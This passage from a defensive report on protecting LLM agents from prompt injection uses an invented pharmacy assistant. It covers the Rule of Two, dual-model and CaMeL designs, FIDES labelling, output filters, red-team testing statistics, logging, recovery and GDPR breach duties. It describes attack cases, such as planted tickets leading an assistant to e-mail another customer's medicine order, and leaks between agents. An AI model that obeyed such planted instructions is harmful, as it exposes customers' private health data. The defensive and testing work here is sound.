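
Property C is broader than Willison's condition because it covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, which do harm without sending anything out.

Meta allows two exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties may have them if a person approves its actions or the operator has another reliable way to validate them. An agent may also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, the pharmacy's assistant could read suppliers' websites first, then permanently lose its web and e-mail tools, and only then open order records. Any planted text would still be in its context alongside the private data, but the assistant would have no way to send the data out.

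The rule is awkward for a support desk. The pharmacy's assistant has to read and answer tickets, which gives it A and C, so under a strict reading it may not look up orders. The pharmacy might argue that a customer's own order is not private from that customer. That argument is reasonable if the customer's ticket is the only outside text in the session, but not if the assistant also reads a web page, because the page's author has no right to see the order.

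Meta presents the rule as design advice and reports no tests of it. It also says the rule does not cover lesser consequences of injection, such as misinformation in a reply. An assistant can therefore follow the rule and still tell someone to take too many tablets.

### Planning before reading

Some designs let an agent use private data and outside text in the same job by preventing the text from determining the agent's actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools.

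Ordinary software passes material between the privileged model and the quarantined model. If the privileged model needs an e-mail address from a document, it sends the quarantined model a request to find one. The software stores the answer under a label such as $VAR1 and shows the privileged model only the label, so instructions hidden in the document never reach the model that can act on them. The privileged model can then call the e-mail tool with $VAR1 as the recipient, and the software inserts the address when the tool runs.

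Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this design among six patterns that share one principle: once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger a listed action that nobody wanted |
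| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the wording of a planned e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only as labelled variables | Falsify what a variable contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify data that the program passes on |
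| Context minimisation | The software deletes the request before the model writes the reply | Influence what the software looks up |

For customer service, the researchers recommend the action selector and context minimisation patterns. Several of the other patterns treat the user's request as trustworthy and guard only against malicious content in documents, but at the pharmacy the request is the ticket, which anyone can write.

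With those two patterns, the pharmacy's model would translate a ticket into an entry from a fixed list, such as "delivery date for order 4417". The software would check that the order belongs to the sender, look up the date and delete the ticket from the context. The model would then write the reply in a fresh call from the date alone, so a passage planted in the ticket could not affect the wording. This makes the assistant less useful, because it cannot handle requests that are not on the list and its reply ignores everything else the customer wrote, including that she has run out of tablets.

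The paper also describes a chatbot that answers questions about medicine leaflets. The model finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word, so the model cannot invent a dose. A user could still manipulate the search so that it leaves out a warning. The design also assumes that leaflets are trustworthy because the industry is heavily regulated, so an outsider's false leaflet would reach the customer. The researchers add that where a chatbot may only repeat the leaflet, even telling someone to ask a doctor could count as medical advice. The pharmacy should therefore check that its standard answer, a referral to a pharmacist, is lawful wherever it sells.

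The paper's ten case studies are only designs, which the researchers analysed but did not attack. They conclude that no single pattern is likely to be enough and that general-purpose agents still cannot be given such guarantees.

### CaMeL

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind identified a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model reads the notes and returns a different address that an attacker planted there. The assistant follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

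DeepMind's remedy is CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Because the program extracted Bob's address from the notes, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. The interpreter applies the operator's rules before each tool call. Under a typical rule, the system sends an e-mail at once if the recipient is known and otherwise asks the user first.

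The design can also protect privacy. The privileged model receives the request but not the data, and the quarantined model can be smaller because reading is easier than planning. A pharmacy could therefore rent the privileged model and run the quarantined model on its own computers, so that order records never reach the supplier.

In the revised version of *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this as comparable performance with nearly all attacks eliminated. A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but the size of the loss depends on the tasks, the model and the rules, and it was 50 points for the strict tracking system that Choi and colleagues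 tested.

The CaMeL paper does not claim to have solved prompt injection. Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users may tire of approving actions. Willison says he struggles with such rules despite two decades of work in application security.

The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for job applicants' details, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. It did not change the first two agents' plans, because their planning models never received it. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user.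 The notification agent's planning model therefore received the planted instruction and added a step that e-mailed the details to an outsider.

The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that data stays untrusted when it passes from one agent to another. On a version of AgentDojo that the researchers extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with separate channels. Individual protection scored so well because the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. Separate channels reduced task completion, although only slightly for the strongest of the five models. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the study is not an independent check.

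### Labelling the pharmacy's data

Information-flow control labels data, passes the labels on to anything made from that data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which applies this technique to agents. Each label records integrity, which is trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality, which in the simplest version is public or private.

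Suppose a supervisor asks the pharmacy's assistant to work through the open tickets. An outsider has filed one containing a planted request to send the order of another customer, Maria, to a given e-mail address. The model accepts the request as legitimate.

1. The software fetches the ticket and labels it untrusted, because anyone could have written it. To keep the example simple, it also labels the ticket public.
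2. The assistant looks up Maria's order, and the software labels the record trusted and private.
3. The assistant drafts an e-mail from the ticket and the record. The software labels the draft untrusted because of the ticket and private because of the record.
4. The assistant calls the e-mail tool with the draft and the address. The address came from the ticket, so it is untrusted.
5. Before the tool runs, an ordinary program applies the pharmacy's rule that private data may not go to an untrusted address. It refuses the call.

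The labelling in steps 3 and 4 follows a single formula:

label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where the x's are everything that went into the result and ⊔ takes the stricter value of each part. The outsider can reword the passage endlessly without affecting the outcome, because the program in step 5 reads the labels and not the text.

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Once the assistant has read one ticket, everything it writes therefore counts as untrusted, including an address it copied from Maria's own account, and the rule would block almost every useful e-mail. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text in variables, much as the dual-model pattern does. The assistant refers to the address on the account by a variable name, and the software fills in the address with its original label.

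Sometimes the planning model needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether a ticket is a complaint. FIDES can have an isolated model answer yes or no, or choose from a list. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three, far too little to hold an instruction. The pharmacy can accept such answers even though they come from untrusted text.

### What the rule blocks and what it misses

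The rule sometimes blocks honest requests, such as the ticket asking for an invoice to go to a new e-mail address. Because the invoice is private and the address comes from a ticket, the software refuses even if the customer wrote the ticket herself. The pharmacy could direct her to her account settings, confirm the change through her old address and then treat the new one as trusted. She would get her invoice, but the assistant would not have saved her any work.

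The rule also lets some leaks through. Suppose the outsider has an account with the pharmacy, and the planted passage contains an instruction to send Maria's order to the address on that account. The address comes from the pharmacy's own records, so it is labelled "trusted" and the rule allows the e-mail.

A better confidentiality label lists the people who may read each item. Maria's order would carry the list {Maria, staff} and the outsider's account {outsider, staff}. Anything made from both may go only to people on both lists, here the staff, so the software would refuse to send it to the outsider. Microsoft's post shows that this version can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In its example, an employee asks an agent to answer his mail, which includes unpublished sales figures from one colleague and a question about them from another, who isn't allowed to see them yet. Only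 the employee is on both lists, so the agent cannot send the figures without his approval.

These labels still leave two gaps. One is that FIDES restricts direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's decisions, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. A planted passage might lead the assistant to close a ticket if Maria has ordered a certain medicine and leave it open if she hasn't. If the pharmacy lets the assistant close tickets freely, the assistant sends no private text, but the outsider still learns something about Maria's health from whether the ticket is closed.

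Labels also don't show whether text is true or permissible. If the false leaflet arrives through the suppliers' feed, the software labels it trusted and public, and the assistant can send the leaflet's dosage advice to any customer. Labelling the leaflet untrusted would help only if the pharmacy barred all untrusted text from replies. Costa and colleagues note a milder case, in which an e-mail makes the isolated model write an empty summary, so the agent performs the right actions with the wrong content.

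### How many tasks FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. They labelled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. No attack succeeded with the rules in force, but 21 did without them. This suggests that hiding text in variables is not enough if the agent may look inside them at any time.

The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. In the middle column, the software tracks labels and enforces rules but the model reads everything directly.

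| Setting | No protection | Labels and rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than labels and rules alone, but many fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of the failures were by design, since many banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, such as scheduling a payment, and the rules exist to prevent that. In other cases GPT-4o confused the names of variables or read untrusted data it did not need. These errors reduced the number of travel tasks completed, and the variables did little to help there because the rules allowed most of those tasks anyway.

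Those mistakes should become rarer as models improve. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The deliberate refusals will remain even with better models, because the program that checks the labels decides without using the model.

AgentDojo has flaws as a benchmark. Costa and colleagues found that it counted some blocked attacks as successful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of AgentDojo's planted passages overwrite information the user's task needs, such as the details of a bill, so no agent could complete the task. This distorts scores for completing users' tasks under attack, but not the figures in the table.

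### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (20 May 2026) announced that the company had added a version of FIDES to Agent Framework, its free toolkit for building agents. Its developers still classed FIDES as experimental, and anyone building an agent has to switch it on. In Microsoft's demonstration, an agent sorts bug reports on a public website, and one report contains a planted request to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The agent may read the file, but the file's private label then prevents the agent from posting publicly.

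Microsoft lists several limitations. The most serious for a busy operator is that the software treats results from any unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the pharmacy forgot to label its order lookup, the rules would let the assistant send orders anywhere. Untrusted text also affects the labels for the rest of the job unless the developer explicitly removes it.

In its later post on information-flow control, Microsoft reports that it also worked with GitHub, which it owns, to add experimental support to Copilot CLI, a programming assistant. The support covers only some tools and needs a special setting. GitHub's connector for agents can also label its results, marking material from public projects as untrusted and material from private ones as private. Neither post says how many operators have turned these features on. CaMeL began as a research system, and Peters-Gill and colleagues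 were still testing it on benchmarks in October 2026.

### Checking what leaves

The pharmacy can also inspect outgoing messages, whichever design it uses. The easiest channels to close are those customers rarely need. The software can remove remote images from replies, so that a browser has nothing to fetch, and delete links to websites outside a short list. Microsoft suggests treating a link to any unlisted site as a public channel, subject to the same rules as an e-mail to a stranger.

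How the assistant gets its links matters as much as where they lead. A web address that the model composes can hold an entire order record, while each choice from 1,000 fixed addresses carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits, roughly enough for three digits. Meta therefore recommends that an agent visit only addresses it received from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed. Restrictions on links have had gaps. EchoLeak, for example, reached the attacker's server through a Teams address on Microsoft's allowlist.

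A destination allowlist does the same for e-mail and tool calls. The pharmacy's assistant might be allowed to write only to the customer's registered address, two couriers and the pharmacists' mailbox. An attacker then has to gain access to one of those mailboxes or already own one, as the outsider with an account does.

Personal data scanners check the content of outgoing messages. A general scanner searches for patterns such as card numbers and postcodes, but a pharmacy's legitimate replies are full of names and addresses. A scanner works better if it can compare each message with the order database and hold any that contains details from a record other than the recipient's. It will still miss disguised data, such as the numbers that Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in Fairoze and colleagues' tests. Attackers can also hide data in invisible characters, so the software should strip these from every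 message.

Content classifiers check whether a reply breaks a rule. They suit the dosage problem because they work the same way whether the advice came from a planted leaflet, an outdated article or the model's own knowledge. In an invented example, the pharmacy sends 10,000 replies a day, 50 of which contain dosage advice, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 45 real breaches and about 100 harmless replies, so nearly a third of its alarms would be correct. Ordinary mistakes are probably more common than attacks, so a classifier that catches both has more to find. A false alarm also does little harm here, because the software can replace the flagged reply with a referral to a pharmacist.

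Attackers can exploit a classifier that assigns a single label to a whole message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this weakness in filters that check whether a request is on topic, since a user can combine a permitted question with a forbidden one. A classifier at the pharmacy should therefore check each sentence of a reply as well as the whole reply, because advice about a dose can be a single line in a long message about delivery.

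### Asking a person

Human confirmation is the last resort in nearly all of these designs. It is Meta's main exception to the Rule of Two, and both CaMeL and FIDES can prompt a person for approval when a rule would otherwise block an action. Confirmation works best when the person expects the request. Someone who has told an assistant to send an e-mail will probably be willing to check the draft, though this is harder on a smart speaker than on a screen.

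The usual objection to human approval is approval fatigue, the tendency to agree without reading after too many requests. Microsoft says human approval scales poorly and makes reviewers less vigilant. Willison points out that even experts lapse, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing e-mail in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on mental fatigue and a 2017 study of privacy notifications in apps, which people may stop reading if they find them annoying. This indirect evidence makes fatigue plausible among people who review agents' requests, but it does not show what share of harmful requests a tired reviewer would approve.

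The workload alone is a reason to require fewer checks. If a pharmacist spent 20 seconds checking each of 10,000 replies a day, the checks would take almost 56 hours. If the software flagged only the 2% of replies that conflicted with a label or a rule, they would take 67 minutes, and the pharmacist would have some reason to read each one.

The request also has to give the reviewer enough information to decide. Microsoft proposes showing where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access to the private data, although its May release gives only a rough reason for a block. The software should show the recipient and full text from the pending tool call, not the assistant's description of them, just as it should show the exact content when asking about saving a note.

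## Testing, monitoring and cleaning up after an attack

The pharmacy can test whether its allowlists and labels work by attacking a copy of its assistant. Published results for the model are a poor substitute, because the same model's resistance to attack can vary between products. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

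### Designing a test

The copy should have the same model, settings and tools as the live assistant, but no real customers. Staff fill its database with invented people and connect its e-mail tool to mailboxes that the pharmacy owns. Each invented person has unique details, such as a made-up street. If such a detail turns up in a message to someone else, the testers know which record leaked.

The testers then list everyone who can write to each part of the buffer, including individual fields inside trusted records, and plant test content in each part.

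| Source | Who can write to it | What the testers plant |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Anyone who can reach the web form | A request for an invented customer's order |
| Order record | Customers, through the delivery instructions | A marker instruction |
| Suppliers' leaflets | Suppliers, or anyone who gets into the feed | A false dose, with no instruction |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can comment | A marker instruction in hidden text |
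| Notes | The assistant, from earlier jobs | A false claim in a ticket, to see whether it becomes a note |

A marker instruction asks for something harmless and easy to spot, such as a made-up word in the reply. If the word appears, text from that source can steer the assistant, and the testers should try the source again with requests for invented records. If it doesn't appear, the wording may have been too weak. The assistant may sometimes give dosage advice even without the false leaflet, so the testers ask the same questions with and without it and compare the results.

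Testers who read only the replies will miss some attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second check scored whether its reply revealed the attack. In one scenario, attackers had to make the agent mark an e-mail about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of a summary, so the user saw nothing unusual. Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the competitors could read the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger.

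Leaks, content breaches and completed tasks need separate counts. Suppose the pharmacy tests a new filter and gets these invented results:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 12 of 400 attempts | 2 of 400 attempts |
| Content breaches | 30 of 400 attempts | 28 of 400 attempts |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 184 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

The filter lowers the overall attack success rate from 5.25% to 3.75%. The separate counts are more informative because they show that the filter stops most leaks, barely reduces dosage advice and prevents the assistant from finishing about one ordinary task in six.

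A fixed list of attacks also goes out of date. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. American and British testers then wrote new attacks for that model using some of the benchmark's office tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on the tasks they had held back. The pharmacy's testers should likewise rewrite the attack passages that fail.

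### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% in 300. A published attack success rate therefore means very little without the number of attempts, because the same assistant could have a rate of 1% or 63% depending on whether the tester counted single attempts or batches of a hundred.

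But real attempts are not independent. If the assistant always obeys one particular passage out of a hundred and never obeys the other 99, its rate per attempt is still 1%. An attacker who picks one passage at random and files it a hundred times has a 1% chance of success, while one who files all hundred passages is certain to succeed. The formula, which assumes independence, wrongly gives 63% for both.

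Published results show how large the error can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has published results for Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, from tests in which the attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. The fourth column below applies the formula to the rate per attempt.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
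|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, programming | 0.56% | 200 | 67% of scenarios | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% of scenarios | 1 of 14 (7%) |

In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. CAISI found a milder version of this pattern when it repeated five attacks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, every attack would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

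Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances of success, but Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make detection more likely. A test report should therefore state the number of attempts per scenario, whether the testers reworded them, the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It should also break the results down by the attacker's goal, as CAISI recommends, because leaking a delivery date does less damage than leaking a list of medicines.

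### What to log

After an attack on the live system, the pharmacy can reconstruct only what it has recorded. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the foundation's online AI Exchange, has a detailed list of what to log. For the pharmacy it comes to roughly this:

| Event | What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| An item enters the buffer | Source, writer, time, hash, job number | Which jobs read a given ticket |
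| The assistant saves a note | The same, plus whose file it went into and what else was in the context | Which notes may derive from that ticket |
| The assistant calls a tool | Tool, arguments, whose rights it used, who or what approved the call | What left the system and where it went |
| The assistant replies | Text, model version, settings, anything a filter removed | Whether staff can reproduce the reply |

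A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing one character changes the code, so investigators can use it to find exact copies of a planted passage and to detect later edits. The hash will not match notes in which the assistant has paraphrased the passage. Investigators can find those notes only if the log records what the assistant had read when it wrote each one.

OWASP recommends keeping the log where the agent cannot alter it and making any tampering evident. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, similarly recommends a signed, append-only record of changes to an AI system's data.

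The log contains personal data, because it keeps copies of tickets, order records and replies. A thief who gains access to it can read that data without planting a passage. NSA advises giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input, and the log should have at least that much protection. An append-only log also makes old personal data hard to delete. The pharmacy could keep the full text in a separate store for, say, 60 days, and keep the hashes and the links between items for longer. After 60 days it could still trace where a planted ticket went, but could no longer read its contents. Even the hashes can be personal data, since anyone can hash a guessed telephone number and look for a match.

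Some entries should trigger an immediate alert. OWASP's examples include an agent repeatedly making requests that the access rules block, and an agent performing a sensitive operation soon after fetching outside material. The pharmacy could also add one invented customer to its live database. No legitimate task requires opening that record, so any access to it is suspicious.

Usage limits give staff more time to react to an attack. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 interactions takes about a week if the limit is one a minute. If the pharmacy accepts five tickets a day from each account, 100 attempts from one account take 20 days. An attacker can open more accounts, which is why OWASP also recommends a cap on total use.

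A second AI system can help monitor the log, but it also reads the planted passages. OWASP warns that a defensive agent is part of the attack surface, so the monitoring agent should have no tools that can send data out.

### Recovery, step by step

Suppose that at 10:00 on a Thursday, a pharmacist discovers that the assistant e-mailed Maria's order to another customer's account on Tuesday.

The pharmacy first blocks all of the assistant's outside actions. It switches off the e-mail and web tools and prevents changes to records, while staff answer tickets by hand. OWASP advises doing this in the surrounding infrastructure, so that it works even if the agent doesn't follow instructions. Adding a line to the system prompt to stop the assistant from sending e-mail would fail if the assistant followed the planted passage instead.

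Next, the pharmacy revokes the assistant's credentials, the keys it uses to open the order database and the mail system. An attacker who has obtained one of these keys may be able to use it even while the assistant is off.

Staff preserve the evidence before deleting anything, because deleting the suspicious ticket at once could destroy the only record of how the attack worked. They suspend automatic deletion and copy the assembled context from Tuesday's job, the notes, the help articles, the queue and the log to a place that no agent reads.

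The investigators look for the planted item by working backwards from the e-mail through everything in the buffer for that job. They rerun the job in the test copy, leaving out a different untrusted item each time, until the leak stops. They can ask the assistant why it sent the e-mail, but OWASP cautions that a model's stated reasoning is just more output and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

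Tracing comes next. Let S₀ contain only the planted ticket. The investigators repeatedly apply the rule

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ {everything written by jobs that read an item in Sₖ}

until nothing new appears. Suppose three jobs read the ticket and saved two notes. Fourteen later jobs read those notes and saved five more, and six further jobs read the five without saving anything. The pharmacy then has 23 jobs and seven notes to examine. Many will be harmless, because a job can read a passage without acting on it, but staff have to check every message those jobs sent for other customers' data.

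The pharmacy then deletes the ticket, the affected notes and any cached or indexed copies from its live system. It also marks its backups, since restoring one from Wednesday would bring the poisoned data back. It can rebuild useful notes from the customers' own records.

To check whether the repair works, staff put the preserved ticket back into the test copy, with the new protections switched on, and run the job again. The number of clean runs they need depends on how often the attack worked before the repair. If it worked in 20% of runs, the chance of 50 clean runs in a row without a real improvement would be about 0.001% (0.8⁵⁰). If it worked in only 2%, that chance would be 36%, and staff would need about 150 clean runs to bring it down to 5%.

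Finally, the pharmacy issues new credentials and reopens the assistant in stages, perhaps with a pharmacist approving all outgoing e-mail for the first few days. Staff add the attack to the standard tests they run whenever they change the model, the prompt or a tool.

### If the attack has reached the weights

None of these steps repairs poisoned weights, which the pharmacy's supplier would have to retrain or roll back.

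If the pharmacy has fine-tuned the model on its tickets, tracing has to cover training runs as well as jobs. For example, if the planted ticket arrived in March and the pharmacy trained on closed tickets in June, it would have to restore the weights from before the June run, clear the training data of the ticket and everything derived from it, and train again. It would also have to check every job since the June run, including those that never had the ticket in their buffer.

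There can be legal reasons not to train on such material at all. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could access, but committed not to after the regulator intervened. The regulator considers such training a violation of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its statement is about e-mail and direct messages, so it does not settle whether companies may train on support tickets. But the regulator also warns companies against training on health data unless they fully comply with the GDPR, and a pharmacy's tickets contain a lot of health data.

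### When a leak is a personal data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. This covers cases where an assistant exposes personal data by following a planted passage, as well as conventional break-ins. The recipient can be a colleague, as in Costello's ServiceNow test, if that colleague had no right to the data.

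Article 33 requires the organisation to notify its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. The table applies these rules to the pharmacy, although a regulator might judge the doubtful cases differently.

| What the assistant did | Personal data breach | Notify the authority | Tell the customer |
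|---|---|---|---|
| Sent Maria's order, including her medicine, to a stranger | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Changed Maria's delivery address in its notes | Yes | Probably, if a parcel could go astray | Depends on the medicine and who received it |
| Showed a delivery date to the wrong employee | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Tried to send an order, but a rule blocked the e-mail | No | No | No |
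| Gave a customer the wrong dose, without disclosing or changing any data | No | Not under the GDPR | Yes, for her safety |

The pharmacy must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. In Maria's case, the leak happened on Tuesday but the pharmacy became aware of it at 10:00 on Thursday, so it has until 10:00 on Sunday. It will probably not have finished tracing by then, but Article 33 lets it supply information in phases, including the approximate number of people and records affected. If it notifies late, it must give reasons. It must also record every breach, including those it does not have to report.

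### Who has to report it

The duty to notify falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the pharmacy. A model provider that handles the data only on the pharmacy's instructions is normally a processor. If the provider discovers a breach, it must tell the pharmacy without undue delay, and the pharmacy notifies the authority and, where necessary, the customers. The contract between the pharmacy and the provider should therefore name a contact who can respond at weekends.

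If the provider also uses the tickets for its own purposes, such as training its models, it is a controller for that use and has its own duties. Renting out a model does not by itself make the provider responsible for reporting every leak from a product built on it.

A Spanish case from September 2026 illustrates the division, although it did not involve a poisoned assistant. The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report* describes an outsider who allegedly used an AI agent to break into an organisation's system, alter personal data and view invoices. The organisation notified the regulator, the AEPD, which pointed out that the use of a particular model did not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider. The AEPD was still reviewing the report when it published the case.

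### Regulators' guidance and a proposed change

The AEPD had already issued 71 pages of guidance on AI agents in February, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The guidance treats prompt injection and the poisoning of memory and retrieval as threats to personal data, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* explains. It also notes that agents do not always behave the same way, which makes them harder to audit. Another law firm, Pearl Cohen, lists the measures it recommends for memory: separate compartments, sanitisation and strict retention periods.

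Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, has dealt with a simpler problem, employees who put personal data into public AI tools against their employers' rules. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), it concludes from many breach reports that written rules are often not enough. It wants organisations to add technical measures and check that they work, for example by logging how staff use AI and making spot checks. It made the same point to the municipality of Kerteminde but closed the case without further action. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy whose only protection is a sentence in the system prompt would probably struggle to defend itself after a leak.

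The reporting rules may soon change. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus Package* says the European Commission has proposed requiring reports to the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed this threshold on 21 October 2026, along with extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. If the changes become law, the pharmacy would probably still have to report the leak of Maria's order, because it reveals her medicine, but it would have until Monday morning to do so.
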